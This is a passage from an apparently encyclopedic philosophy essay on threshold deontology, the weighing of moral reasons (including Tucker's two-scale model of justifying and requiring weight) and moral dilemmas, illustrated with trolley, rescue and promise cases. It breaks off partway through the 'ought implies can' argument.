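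A related worry is that the view collapses into consequentialism. Suppose someone treats each killing she commits as being as bad as 1,000 deaths she fails to prevent, and always tries to bring about the best result by that measure. She will kill one person only to save more than 1,000, and ten only to save more than 10,000. The Encyclopedia suggests that sliding-scale threshold deontology may always give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism weighted in this way.

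It is also unclear how to reason once the threshold has been passed. Suppose 1,003 people are in danger, and we can save 1,000 of them by killing one bystander or all of them by killing three. If only consequences matter once 1,000 lives are at stake, we should kill three, because three people would then die instead of four. If each killing still needs its own justification, we should kill only one, because the two extra killings would save only three more people. The second answer is more plausible, and it suggests that the constraint continues to apply above the threshold.

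Alexander feared that when the stakes are high enough to override a constraint, the person it protected becomes a mere resource for saving others. Christa Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019) tries to explain how this could be avoided. Johnson follows Judith Jarvis Thomson in distinguishing between infringing a constraint, which means acting contrary to it, and violating it, which means infringing it impermissibly. She then compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik can stop a bomb that will kill 10,001 people only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, which will kill him. We would admire Claudia for acting with joy and without hesitation, but we would be alarmed if Janik did. Johnson thinks Janik should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls tragic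 remorse, which includes guilt and anguish but not the thought that he should have acted otherwise. If so, the bystander has not become a mere resource.

This shows how the view could be coherent. Johnson's argument for accepting it starts, like many absolutists' arguments, from respect for persons. She argues that respect requires us not only to avoid harming people but also to acknowledge those our choices affect, and that we don't sincerely acknowledge them if nothing about their situation could change our decision. An absolutist in Janik's position can say he considered the 10,001 people, but Johnson doubts that they played any real part in his deliberation, since no number of them would have changed his decision. She still thinks five lives are too few to override the duty, because doing harm is much more serious than allowing it. She leaves the exact threshold to reflective equilibrium,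 the process of adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together.

The absolutist can reply that the people in danger make a great difference to what Janik ought to do. He ought to spend his savings, risk his life or break any number of promises to save them, but he may not kill the bystander. Johnson needs the stronger claim that respect for the people in danger must sometimes be able to justify killing the bystander, which the absolutist denies. Her account also has the odd consequence that saving an entire species of tree could not by itself justify breaking someone's little finger, because only beings who deserve respect can contribute to a threshold. The effects on people and perhaps animals might justify it. Johnson accepts this consequence, at least provisionally.

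### Experiments on breaking a rule for a good reason

Threshold deontologists often claim to be describing common-sense morality, and psychologists can test part of that claim. Guy Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, says that most ordinary people would endorse pushing a man off a footbridge to save a thousand lives, or even dozens, while fewer endorse it to save five. He doubts that people who approve at five are making a different kind of judgment from those who approve only at a thousand. They may just disagree about how much harm is enough to justify the killing. The dilemmas in *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014) let researchers look for the point at which people change their minds. In each, killing one person would save 5 to 10 others, 11 to 50, 100 to 150, or thousands.

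In *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Rules* (2006), Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon examined whether people distinguish between breaking a rule and acting wrongly overall. In two experiments, they used trolley cases that put teacups at risk instead of people, so the cases had very little emotional force. People still judged diverting a danger differently from deliberately sacrificing one cup to save several. In a third experiment, they asked separately whether an act broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong all things considered. People answered the two questions differently, and could accept that someone who broke a rule to prevent a catastrophe had still done the right thing.

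This is evidence that ordinary people are neither absolutists, who would call every such act wrong, nor consequentialists who ignore rules. It fits threshold deontology and Ross's view equally well, since Ross also thought that it can be right to do something that a real duty counts against. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether people think that saving fewer lives than the threshold requires does anything to justify the act.

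Surveys that vary the number of lives saved are also hard to interpret. If 40 per cent of people approve of killing one person to save ten, and 80 per cent approve when it would save a thousand, each person might still have a sharp threshold, set at a different number. The rise in approval therefore doesn't show that anyone's threshold is vague or that people's reasons build up gradually.

People can agree that someone broke a rule without thinking that the rule still had moral force. They will agree that an ambulance driver broke the speed limit on the way to a heart attack without thinking that this was even partly wrong. It would be more informative to ask whether the rule-breaker owes anyone an apology or compensation. Most people would presumably say that the ambulance driver doesn't, but that Janik owes something to the bystander's family.

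## What it is for one duty to outweigh another

Ross thought that in the accident case, helping is "more of a duty" than keeping the appointment. He also wrote that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but in the next sentence he said that he could see no general rules for estimating how stringent the competing duties are. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because a balance suggests that duties have amounts of stringency, and if they do, one would expect some rule for comparing them.

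The remarks are consistent if a duty can have a degree of stringency that nobody knows how to calculate. Ross believed something like this about goodness. In a footnote to his example of the 1,001 units, he wrote that an act would do a definite amount of good, although we can't say with any confidence how much. He also compared judging an act to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody works out how beautiful a poem is by reasoning from its particular merits and defects. Ross thought that when duties conflict, we can only study the situation until we form the opinion that one duty is more pressing than the other, and we may be wrong.

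The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross quotes John Rawls's complaint that a theory like Ross's, which has several principles but no criteria for weighing them, is "but half a conception". Ross had already answered that utilitarian opponents such as Moore were no better off. When they have to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure, they too can only rely on an opinion about which is the greater good. That is a fair reply to Moore, but it doesn't explain what we are judging when we judge that one duty outweighs another.

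### Whether weight explains the verdict

On one reading, each duty has a weight, and the duty to help prevails because it weighs more. On another, calling the duty to help stronger only repeats that it prevailed. Henry Richardson defends the second reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral reasoning. He points out that we don't first find out that the duty to help is stronger and then decide to help. His definition of "overridden" doesn't mention strength, and he thinks a claim about strength merely embellishes the conclusion that we ought to help.

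He is surely right about how people think at the roadside. But a duty's weight could explain why we ought to help even if we never think about it. In *The Weight of Reasons* (2025), Tucker separates how morality is structured from how people should deliberate. He says he doesn't need to deliberate to know that he shouldn't shoot the neighbours' noisy children with a pellet gun. The reasons against shooting them still explain why he shouldn't.

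An older argument that conflicts between duties need a common measure rests on Henry Sidgwick's assumption that we can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and more firmly justified. If so, there must be one ultimate standard, which Mill and Sidgwick thought was utility. Richardson rejects the assumption. He follows Rawls, who thought we can revise general principles in light of particular judgments as well as the reverse, so a rational decision need not come from a higher principle. This seems right, so a defender of weights can't simply say that choices would be arbitrary without them.

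A better test is whether we can use the verdicts in some conflicts to predict the verdict in another. As Schroeder observed, helping up someone who has fallen can justify being late for a meeting but not missing a wedding. If weights explain these verdicts, a promise to attend a wedding outweighs helping someone up, which outweighs being on time for a meeting. In a third conflict, between the wedding and the meeting, the promise to attend the wedding should therefore prevail, and this prediction is obviously correct. If calling a duty "stronger" only meant that it prevailed, the first two verdicts would give us no reason to expect the third.

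Richardson could reply that we can make the prediction from more ordinary facts, without adding that one promise weighs more. Missing a wedding may hurt the couple badly, while a few minutes' delay to a meeting hardly matters to anyone. A defender of weights can answer that a suitcase's weight depends on what is in it but still explains why the suitcase tips the scale. The dispute is then about whether facts as different as a couple's feelings and a stranger's injury affect the verdict through something they have in common.

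### A case where the order seems to break down

A case Frances Kamm described in 1985 looks like a counterexample to the idea of a stable order. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can keep your promise, save the child and suffer severe burns, or stand and watch. Suppose, as before, that the rescue weighs 100 units and the promise 25, the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weighing reasons. If your only options were to watch or to be burned saving the child, it would be permissible to watch, so the reason to watch must weigh at least 100. It should then easily outweigh the promise. But it is clearly wrong to stand and watch when you could go to the café as you promised.

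The Encyclopedia explains this by allowing a reason to have different weights against different alternatives. Compared with the rescue, watching spares you severe burns, so the reason to watch weighs 500. Compared with going to the café, watching spares you nothing, so the reason weighs 0, which is less than 25.

This also suggests that we should assign weights to considerations, such as avoiding burns, and not to options, such as watching. Avoiding burns can weigh 500 throughout, because it is simply no reason to watch *rather than* go to the café. The considerations then stay in a fixed order even though the options don't. (The figures still wrongly imply that you must not save the child, which is one motive for giving each reason two kinds of weight.)

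Richardson's warning that we can't infer a consideration's strength in one set of circumstances from its strength in another is more troublesome. Suppose Kelly's promise to Dave outweighs her tiredness today, but her tiredness outweighs a similar promise tomorrow. A defender of weights can say that the promise has become lighter, perhaps because Dave no longer cares whether anyone comes. But a defender who may adjust the weights after every verdict can explain any verdict, so an adjustment must also have consequences in other cases. If Dave's indifference makes the promise lighter when Kelly is tired, it should also make it lighter when somebody offers her a theatre ticket. If it mattered only when she was tired, and nothing explained why, Richardson would be right that calling the promise "lighter" merely records the verdict. Ordinary promises seem to pass this test, at least roughly, which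 is a reason to prefer the explanatory reading.

### What makes a duty more or less stringent

Ross offered no general rules, but he did give some rough guidance. He thought that what he called duties of perfect obligation are very stringent. These are the duties to keep promises, repair the wrongs we have done and return the equivalent of services we have received, and they normally come before doing good in general. He also ranked the duty not to harm people above beneficence, and thought it gives way only when the good is very much greater than the harm. The Encyclopedia's entry on Ross adds that he would surely have said the same about harming someone to keep a promise, though he never did.

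We shouldn't conclude that duties to refrain always defeat duties to act. Paying a debt and repairing a wrong are duties to act, and Ross considered both very stringent. The difference between acting and refraining is clearest when the stakes are equal. It seems worse to break a stranger's leg than to fail to prevent a similar break. David Phillips, who defends much of Ross's theory, explains this by saying that it is vicious to want to harm someone, while failing to help need not involve that desire. But a careless driver doesn't want to hurt anyone, and the duty not to run people over still seems more stringent than the duty to rescue them.

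Promises also differ in how strongly they bind. In *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross said that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more strongly than a promise to go to the theatre with friends, because the visit is more valuable. He also thought that explicit promises bind more strongly than casual ones, and recent promises more strongly than old ones, because the person who promised is more aware of the promise and the other person is more confident that he will keep it. If that is why a promise's age matters, some old promises should lose no strength, since after thirty years of marriage a husband may be more confident in his wife's vow than he was on their wedding day.

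Pickard-Cambridge argued that utilitarianism best explains why some promises bind more strongly than others. According to the Encyclopedia's entry on Ross, Ross's own explanation helps the utilitarian, who would count a sick friend's comfort or a disappointed expectation anyway. Ross's final reply to Pickard-Cambridge was a case in which such considerations don't favour keeping the promise. A dying man leaves his property with someone who promises to pass it on to a third person, who knows nothing about it. A fourth person could make better use of it. Nobody would be disappointed if he got it, and nobody's trust in promises would suffer, but Ross thought that giving it to him would be outrageous. If Ross is right, promises have some force of their own. Pickard-Cambridge could still be right about why some promises have more force than others, because the good at stake could add to a promise's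 weight without being the reason it has any.

Ross also emphasised the agent's relation to the other person, who may be a creditor, a child, a friend or a benefactor. If we can do the same good for a benefactor or a stranger, we should normally choose the benefactor. Ross says that a benefactor has the same claim on our help as anyone else, and a further claim because of what he did for us. Phillips thinks that gratitude instead strengthens the reason we already have to do the benefactor good, and that promises work in a similar way.

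Suppose that a separate duty of gratitude always adds 20 units to the reason to help, while an intensifier multiplies that reason by 1.5. The intensifier adds 5 units if the benefit is worth 10 and 500 if it is worth 1,000, while the separate duty adds 20 in both cases. But a defender of separate duties could let the addition grow with the benefit, so cases with large benefits don't settle which view is right. Acts that do no good are a better test, because an intensifier would add nothing to the reason for doing them, while a separate duty still could.

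Such cases involving promises give evidence both for and against Phillips's view. When Peter can never play his violin again, Chuck's promise to replace the string seems to lapse, as the view would predict. But suppose a man promises to bury his dying friend beside the friend's wife, and doing so would benefit nobody. Most people would say he still has some duty to do it. A defender of the intensifier view would have to find some good in the burial, such as satisfying the dead man's wish.

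### What weight is

This leaves open what a duty or reason has more of when it weighs more. In *The Weight of Reasons*, a paper with the same title as Tucker's book, Fogal and Risberg argue that most theories of reasons have no good answer.

John Broome defines a reason by its part in explaining what one ought to do. He thinks some of these explanations are like the explanation of why a pair of scales tips to one side. A reason for an act is a fact that counts on the act's side in such an explanation, whether or not that side outweighs the other. So the promise in the accident case can be a reason even though one ought to break it. Fogal and Risberg object that Broome takes weights for granted, because he says that they determine what one ought to do but says little about what they are.

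Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star hold that a reason to do something is evidence that you ought to do it, and that the reason's weight is the strength of that evidence, measured by how much it raises the probability that you ought to do it. One objection is that evidence that you ought to do something need not explain why you ought to do it. A wise friend's advice may be excellent evidence that you ought to stop at an accident, but you ought to stop because people are hurt.

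Fogal and Risberg also use Alex Worsnip's objection that evidence about what we ought to do can surely mislead us on balance, yet Kearns and Star's view implies that it can't. Suppose a friend who is usually right about such things mistakenly tells a traveller that he ought to drive on to his appointment. If her advice makes it probable that he ought to drive on, the view implies that he has most reason to do so. Since people ought to do what they have most reason to do, he ought to drive on, so her advice was correct after all. Kearns and Star could deny that we always ought to do what we have most reason to do, but that would be a serious drawback in a theory of reasons.

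A third objection is that a probability can measure how reasons balance, but not how much weight there is on each side. Someone who has been told that a coin is fair should be 50 per cent confident that it will land heads. If she then tosses it a thousand times and gets 500 heads, she should still be 50 per cent confident, although she now has far more evidence. Similarly, the reasons in a choice between two lives may balance as evenly as those in a choice between two biscuits, and a probability of 50 per cent wouldn't show that the reasons about lives are weightier.

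T. M. Scanlon defines outweighing by what would happen if the stronger reason were absent, and he denies that reasons have weights of their own. On his account, soda's being unhealthy outweighs its being tasty if its being unhealthy is a sufficient reason not to drink it, and its taste is not a sufficient reason to drink it but would have been if soda had been healthy. Fogal and Risberg reply with the case of Tobias, who can give a lot of money to a charity, give a little, or steal from it. He ought to give a lot, so he has no sufficient reason to do either of the others. But his reasons for giving a little are clearly stronger than his reasons for stealing.

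Scanlon's definition also covers only reasons for incompatible acts. To compare two reasons for the same act, he suggests asking whether some opposing reason outweighs one and not the other. Kelly's promise to go to the pub is a stronger reason to go than her liking for the beer if, for instance, her tiredness outweighs the liking but not the promise. But she may not be tired, and may have no other reason to stay at home. We could ask which opposing reasons *would* outweigh each one if they existed, but the answer seems to depend on how weighty the reasons already are.

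In earlier work, Schroeder also called it a mistake to think that reasons have weight. He proposed that one reason is weightier than another when it is correct to place more weight on it in deliberation. But a surprise party in the next room can be a reason for the guest of honour to go in, even though the guest can't correctly place any weight on it, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise.

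Fogal and Risberg propose that a reason is a source of support for an act, and its weight is the amount of support it provides. They compare reasons to lamps, which are sources of light. One reason outweighs another if it provides more support than the other provides for a conflicting act. This account of weight also applies easily to reasons that never compete. Anna's reason to rescue a drowning child is stronger than Jens's reason to comfort a frightened one, although nobody has to choose between them. This difference helps explain why Anna would be more to blame than Jens for doing nothing.

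Fogal and Risberg accept that "amount of support" is close to "weight", and a critic may feel that the two are the same. They leave it to moral theories to determine how much support a promise or an injury provides, so Ross couldn't use their account to work out whether 1,001 units of good are enough to justify breaking a promise. But they do say where the explanation stops, and their account is simpler than the alternatives.

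Their examples also cause difficulties for Richardson. "Stronger" can't merely mean that a consideration settled what to do, because Tobias ought neither to give a little nor to steal, and Anna and Jens aren't in conflict. Richardson could say that giving a little would be right if stealing were the only alternative, and that someone who could help only one of the two children ought to rescue the one who is drowning. But he would then be using "stronger" to predict verdicts in cases that haven't arisen, which is how defenders of weight wanted to use it.

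### The comparison with scales

Reasons might not behave much like weights on a scale even if they have weights, but Tucker defends the comparison on the grounds that physical weight comes in degrees and explains things. A laptop dropped on your toe hurts more than a pen because it is heavier. Likewise, the weights of reasons explain why Javon, who has promised to drive a friend to the airport, may cancel to rush his child to hospital but not to avoid spending an extra two cents on petrol. Reasons compete only when they favour incompatible acts, just as a laptop and a pen compete only when someone puts them on opposite pans of a scale.

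John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor object that the weights of reasons don't add up as physical weights do. If you like red things, a bag's being red may be a reason to buy it, and so may its being bright red, but the two together don't give you twice as much reason. Tucker replies that physical weights don't add up in that way either. You can't find the weight of a phone and its processor by adding their separate weights, because the processor is already inside the phone. This is a good answer to the example, since being bright red includes being red. It is harder to say whether reasons that don't overlap can always be added.

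Hawthorne and Magidor also suggest that force might be a better comparison than weight. Tucker thinks the choice makes no difference, because an object's weight on a pan is just the force with which it pushes the pan down. But he thinks we need more than one scale, because some reasons are better at making an act permissible than at making it required. Berker rejects this distinction in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*.

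Michael Titelbaum argues that the comparison would face a problem if decision theory were true, since the theory is stated as a requirement to maximise expected utility, with no mention of weights. Tucker answers that we could put expected utilities on the pans. Suppose you can either save one person for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of saving five. If every life has equal value, the first option has an expected value of one life and the second of half a life, so the first is heavier. Alternatively, we could put the lives themselves on the pans and make each one lighter the less likely we are to save it. Both versions give the same result, so decision theory looks more like an example of weighing than an alternative to it.

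Dalia Drai rejects the comparison between reasons and weights altogether in *Reasons Have no Weight* (2018). Tucker thinks that she and the other critics have misunderstood what it commits us to. He allows that reasons may have nothing corresponding to mass, on which physical weight depends, but says this matters little because the comparison is with everyday balance scales, not physics. He would be more worried if reasons didn't add together, since adding weights together is part of how anyone uses a scale.

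Fogal and Risberg think the unit for measuring a duty's weight could be a matter of convention. Krister Bykvist points out that people chose a certain length to be a metre, and that we could choose the value of a particular pleasure as a unit of value in the same way. Weights also don't have to be exact. The Eiffel Tower presumably has no exact height in nanometres, but it is still taller than a house. However, choosing a unit wouldn't tell us how many units a promise has. We can find that out only through the kind of judgment that Ross described.

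The comparison could still be false of morality. Tucker's example of a system that doesn't weigh reasons is the American law on alcohol. Legislators may have weighed reasons when they set the drinking age at 21, but it is illegal for a 20-year-old student to drink, however good his reason. Some moral theories have a similar structure, including the standard form of rule utilitarianism, on which an act's rightness depends only on whether it breaks the best set of rules. If such a theory is correct, stopping in the accident case is right because the best rule about promises allows for emergencies, not because the victims' need outweighs the appointment.

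## Whether each consideration has one weight or two

If moral considerations have weights, we still need a rule that turns those weights into a verdict. The simplest rule is that an act is permissible if no alternative has weightier reasons in its favour, and required if it is the only permissible act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a tournament in which each act competes with each alternative separately. Suppose you have a job and receive two other offers. You may stay if neither offer has weightier reasons in its favour than staying does. The reasons for the two offers aren't added together against staying, because you can't accept both.

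This rule gives the right answer in the accident case, where stopping to help is the only permissible act. But it is demanding, because whenever you buy something for yourself, you could have spent the money on relieving severe poverty. You may buy it only if your reasons for the purchase justify not doing that instead. Stephen White objects that the rule treats people as responsible for all the suffering they could have prevented.

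### Where the simple rule fails

Suppose someone can save a child from a burning building, but only by suffering severe burns. Most people think that he may go in and that he may stay outside. If reasons can only be heavier than, lighter than or equal to one another, the simple rule permits both acts only if the reasons for them are exactly equal. Now suppose the child is holding a small dog, which the rescuer would save too. That breaks the tie, so he would have to go in. But it is hard to believe that the dog makes the difference if he didn't have to accept severe burns to save the child. Exact ties should also be rare, yet people constantly have several permissible options. This evening you may read, wash the dishes, exercise or give money to charity, and the reasons for these are surely not exactly equal.

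One could say instead that the reasons are on a par, a looser relation than equality. Reasons can remain on a par even if one side improves slightly. But saving the child is morally better than standing by, so there is presumably more moral reason to do it, in which case the simple rule forbids standing by. Tucker (2022), in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons*, concludes that parity solves only one of the two problems.

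Someone who thinks morality always requires the best act could accept that standing by is wrong. In *The Weight of Reasons*, the fullest defence so far of the idea that reasons have two weights, Tucker concedes that this view needs only one weight for each reason. But the view also implies that eating out is wrong whenever the money would do more good elsewhere.

A less drastic change would be to permit any act whose reasons are good enough, say at least a fifth as weighty as the reasons for any alternative. The rescuer may then stay outside if avoiding the burns weighs at least a fifth as much as the child's life. But the same rule would let him save one stranger when he could save five others just as easily and without being hurt, and most people think that would be wrong. It seems that avoiding burns can justify doing less good in cases where an equally weighty reason of another kind cannot.

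### Justifying weight and requiring weight

Joshua Gert, in *Requiring and justifying* (2003), distinguished two dimensions of a reason's strength. Its justifying weight is its power to make an act permissible, and its requiring weight is its power to make the alternatives impermissible. In *Perform a Justified Option* (2014), he says he has used the distinction to criticise views on which rationality always requires maximising, and to explain why people typically have so many rational options. Tucker and others have applied the distinction to morality.

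Tucker compares measuring the two weights to measuring the strength of an athlete's legs and arms, which takes two different lifts. His example is the enjoyment of eating out when the money could instead buy meals for hungry children. To measure its justifying weight, we ask how many children the money could feed while eating out remained permissible. Tucker thinks it could feed at least five. To measure its requiring weight, we ask how many it could feed while eating out remained *required*. Eating out isn't required even if the money would feed only one child, since nobody does wrong by giving up a dinner to feed a child. If feeding one child has 1 unit of each weight, the enjoyment has a justifying weight of at least 5 and a requiring weight of at most 1. Some philosophers think its requiring weight is zero, so that it would be morally permissible to burn the money. Tucker often assumes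 this for simplicity, but ultimately argues that self-interested reasons must have a little requiring weight.

Under the new rule, an act is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight for each alternative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's figures, avoiding the burns has 500 units of justifying weight but only 5 of requiring weight, while saving the child has 100 of each.

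| Act | Justifying weight for it | Requiring weight for the alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the child | 100 | 5 | Permissible |
| Stand by | 500 | 100 | Permissible |

A small improvement no longer changes the verdict. If the dog adds 10 units of each weight, the requiring weight for the rescue rises to 110, far below 500. If each further child adds 100, standing by remains permissible with five children in the building and becomes wrong with six. The burns' requiring weight of 5 matters only when there is very little to gain. For example, it would be wrong to accept severe burns to fetch a toy worth 3 units. Anyone who thinks people may do as they like with their own bodies will set that weight at 0.

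Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, explains the rule with a picture. A bar joins the pans of an ordinary balance, so whatever pushes one pan down pushes the other up. On such a balance, a reason can push an act towards permissibility only in proportion to how much it pushes the alternative towards impermissibility. Tucker removes the bar and uses two scales. One determines whether the act is permissible, and the other determines whether the alternative is impermissible. If both are true, the act is required.

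In *Weighing Reasons Against*, Tucker (2022) applies the model to Liv, a soldier who can save five others by throwing herself on a grenade. Suppose saving them has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 500, while saving her own life has a justifying weight of 1,000 and no requiring weight. On the first scale, the justifying weight of 500 for throwing herself on the grenade exceeds the requiring weight of 0 for staying safe, so she may throw herself on it. On the second, the justifying weight of 1,000 for staying safe exceeds the requiring weight of 500 for throwing herself on the grenade, so she may also stay safe. If there are more than two options, each needs its own scale.

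Tucker argues that two scales can't be less plausible than one, because someone who thinks the two weights are always equal can put the same number on both. This is a good reason to use the two-scale model when comparing theories, but it doesn't show that the two weights ever differ. For that we have to rely on cases like the burns.

The burns case also leaves room for other explanations. The figure of 500 can't belong to burns as such, because if a stranger would suffer them, it is much less clear that the rescuer could let the child die to prevent them. Samuel Scheffler describes a prerogative, which is a permission to give one's own interests extra weight. Tucker treats "prerogative" as another name for something with justifying weight and no requiring weight. But one could reply that a prerogative belongs to the person, so we needn't say that the burns themselves have two weights. Another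 suggestion is that the burns are a reason for staying outside but not a reason against going in. Tucker answers that this merely renames the distinction, and he seems right, since the burns would still help to make staying outside permissible without helping to make going in wrong.

### Kamm's case with two weights

In Kamm's café case, you may watch the fire rather than be burned saving the child, but you may not watch it rather than keep your promise to meet a friend. Letting a reason's weight depend on the alternative explains both judgments, since avoiding burns is no reason to watch rather than go to the café. But if each reason has only one weight, going to the café has 500 units in its favour from avoiding the burns and 25 from the promise, against 100 for the rescue, so you would be forbidden to save the child. Here is the result if each reason has two weights and the promise has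 25 units of each.

| Comparison | Justifying weight for the first act | Requiring weight for the second act | Is the first act permissible against the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch or save the child | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Watch or go to the café | 0 | 25 | No |
| Save the child or watch | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Save the child or go to the café | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Go to the café or save the child | 525 | 100 | Yes |
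| Go to the café or watch | 25 | 0 | Yes |

You may therefore save the child or go to the café, but you may not simply watch. The sums of 30 and 525 assume that the weights of the promise and the burns can be added together, though the verdicts would be the same if we used only the larger figure in each pair. Two weights would not be enough on their own, because if avoiding burns gave watching a justifying weight of 500 against every alternative, it would exceed the promise's 25, and you would be allowed to break your promise for nothing.

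### Which permissible act is better

The calculation of permissibility doesn't show that saving the child is *better* than standing by. An act is supererogatory, or beyond duty, only if it is permissible and morally better than another permissible act. Matthew Bedke and Justin Snedegar both point out that the two weights, as defined, determine only which acts are permissible or required. We can't rank acts as better or worse by their justifying weight, since standing by, with 500, would then be better than the rescue, with 100.

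Daniel Muñoz proposes that one act is better than another if it has more requiring weight in its favour. The rescue has 100 and standing by has 5, so the rescue is better, and since both are permissible, it goes beyond duty. This also makes sense of the thought that someone ought to do more than he is required to do, because he ought to do the best permissible act.

Muñoz's proposal implies that an act can go beyond duty only if there is some reason not to do it. Douglas Portmore gives the example of a person who is required to send her mother a birthday card, but ought to send flowers. If sending flowers is better because it has more requiring weight, something must justify sending only the card, such as the expense of the flowers. If a neighbour offered to deliver free flowers and there were no reason to refuse, sending them would be a duty. Not everyone will accept this, because philosophers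 disagree about whether going beyond duty has to involve a sacrifice.

Many defenders of two weights prefer to add a third, often called commending weight, which makes an act better without making the alternatives wrong. The flowers could then have 10 units of commending weight and no requiring weight, so sending them would be better than sending only a card but would never be a duty. Defenders who add this third weight accept Bedke and Snedegar's point, since they use justifying and requiring weight to settle what is permissible and commending weight to settle what is better.

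A case with two children makes the choice between these proposals harder. Suppose the rescuer can carry out both children as easily as one, and would suffer the same burns either way. He may stay outside, because the justifying weight of 500 exceeds the requiring weight of 200 for saving both. But he may not go in and save only one. Saving one spares him nothing compared with saving both, so he has no justifying weight to set against the requiring weight of 100 for saving the second child. On Muñoz's proposal, saving one child is still better than saving neither, by 100 to 5, so a wrong act is better than a permissible one.

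Tucker rejects that result. He holds that permissible acts are always better than impermissible alternatives, and that commending weight ranks only acts with the same status. But this implies that leaving both children to die is morally better than saving one. Muñoz's result seems easier to accept, since we can blame the rescuer for leaving the second child behind and still be glad, for the first child's sake, that he went in.

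A theory with three weights may seem able to explain anything. Tucker compares himself to a scout who judges American football players by their speed, strength and catching, because no single measure predicts how well they will play. He says he wants the simplest theory that doesn't radically revise our judgments about what is permissible. The comparison is fair if we can use the weights to make predictions too. Once we have measured the justifying weight of a dinner against one charity, we should be able to predict when the dinner would justify turning down another. Commending weight needs similar tests, or it will only record which permissible acts we already think are better.

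### Switching between options

Sergio Tenenbaum worries that if reasons could have more justifying than requiring weight, people could switch arbitrarily between options. Suppose the rescuer goes in and is already burned when he reaches the child. Could he then leave without her, given that staying outside was also permissible?

Gert and Tucker have both published replies to Tenenbaum. They could answer him by comparing complete courses of action, which Tucker thinks we should do anyway. The rescuer can stay outside, go in and bring the child out, or go in and leave without her. Compared with bringing her out, leaving without her spares him no burns, so it has no justifying weight against a requiring weight of 100 and is wrong.

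That answer doesn't cover separate occasions. Someone might face two similar fires a year apart and, on a whim, save the child in one but not the other. The model permits this, which seems acceptable, since having been a hero once doesn't oblige anyone to be one again. But suppose he faces many fires and always leaves the children of one race behind. His choices seem wrong, although the burns would have justified staying outside on each occasion. The weights of the burns and the children's lives don't explain the wrong by themselves, but a defender of two weights could say that fairness is a further consideration with its own requiring weight.

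### Berker's objection

Berker thinks we have no good reason to believe in the two kinds of weight. He argues that we can't define a reason's weight by the conditions under which an act has some overall status, such as being permissible, or by what pushes the act towards that status. Tucker defines weight in this way. In his 2020 paper, a consideration has justifying weight for an act if it makes the act permissible unless something with enough requiring weight opposes it. It has requiring weight if it makes the alternative impermissible unless something with enough justifying weight opposes it.

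Tucker defines each kind of weight in terms of the other, and says this is harmless because we can also define "necessary" and "possible" in terms of each other. That may answer a charge of circularity, but Berker objects to defining weight by overall status, which Tucker would still be doing even if the definitions were not circular.

Tucker says that the pleasure of eating a cookie pushes the act towards permissibility. But if nothing counts against eating the cookie, the act is permissible even without the pleasure. The pleasure makes a difference to permissibility only when something counts against eating. It would be better to define justifying weight as the amount of opposition a reason can withstand, which is what the restaurant test measures. A critic could still object that this definition gives a way to detect the weight without explaining what it is. Fogal and Risberg hold that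 weight is the amount of support a reason provides. That looks like a single amount, so a defender of two weights would have to distinguish support for an act's being permissible from support for its being required.

Berker also argues that the rules proposed for combining the two weights have wildly implausible implications about what to do. A simple case causes trouble for the rule used above. Suppose that saving the child would burn your arm severely, but if you stay where you are, a falling beam will burn your legs twice as badly. Let avoiding the burns to your arm have a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, and avoiding the burns to your legs a justifying weight of 1,000 and a requiring weight of 10. Staying put has a justifying weight of 500, because it spares your arm. The rescue has a requiring weight of only 110, which is 100 for the child and 10 for your legs. The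 rule therefore permits you to stay, although you would suffer more and the child would die.

The obvious repair is to first work out which option is worse for you overall, and then count only a net saving as a justification. Staying put then has no justifying weight, so you must save the child. But this makes what sparing your arm can justify depend on what would happen to your legs. Tucker could accept this, since he thinks a reason's weight can depend on the circumstances. However, the more weights depend on circumstances, the less we can learn about one choice by measuring the weights in another.

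## Conflicts that neither duty wins, and what an overridden duty leaves behind

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to avenge his brother and fight an army he thought evil, so he considered leaving to join the Free French. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving might make no difference to the war. He believed he had a duty to do each, and he couldn't do both. Whether we give each duty one weight or two, it isn't obvious that either outweighs the other.

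Some philosophers think cases like this are genuine moral dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a genuine dilemma ought to do each of two acts and can do either, but can't do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Whatever he does, he fails to do something he ought to have done. Plato's case of the mad friend is a conflict but not a dilemma, because the danger clearly overrides the duty to return the weapons. Everyone agrees that pro tanto duties conflict, but philosophers dispute whether all-things-considered duties ever do.

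The conflict in Sartre's case may come only from the student's ignorance. If he knew that he would make a real difference to the war, perhaps he should go, and if he knew that he wouldn't, perhaps he should stay. Cases with two identical claims avoid this complication. Suppose a lifeguard can save either of two drowning twins but not both. The same duty applies to both twins, so ranking some duties above others doesn't help. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses.

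Opponents of dilemmas usually say that the lifeguard's duty is to save one twin *or* the other, so if she saves one, she has done everything she ought to do. This seems right. Someone who can afford to support only one of several good charities does nothing wrong by picking one. The same answer is less satisfying for Sophie, because she must choose a victim as well as someone to save.

### The argument from "ought implies can"

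The best-known argument against dilemmas starts from the claim that nobody ought to do what they can't. McConnell (1978) sets out a version of it in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*. Let A be saving the first twin and B be saving the second.

1. The lifeguard ought to do A.
2. She ought to do B.
3. She can't do both A and B.
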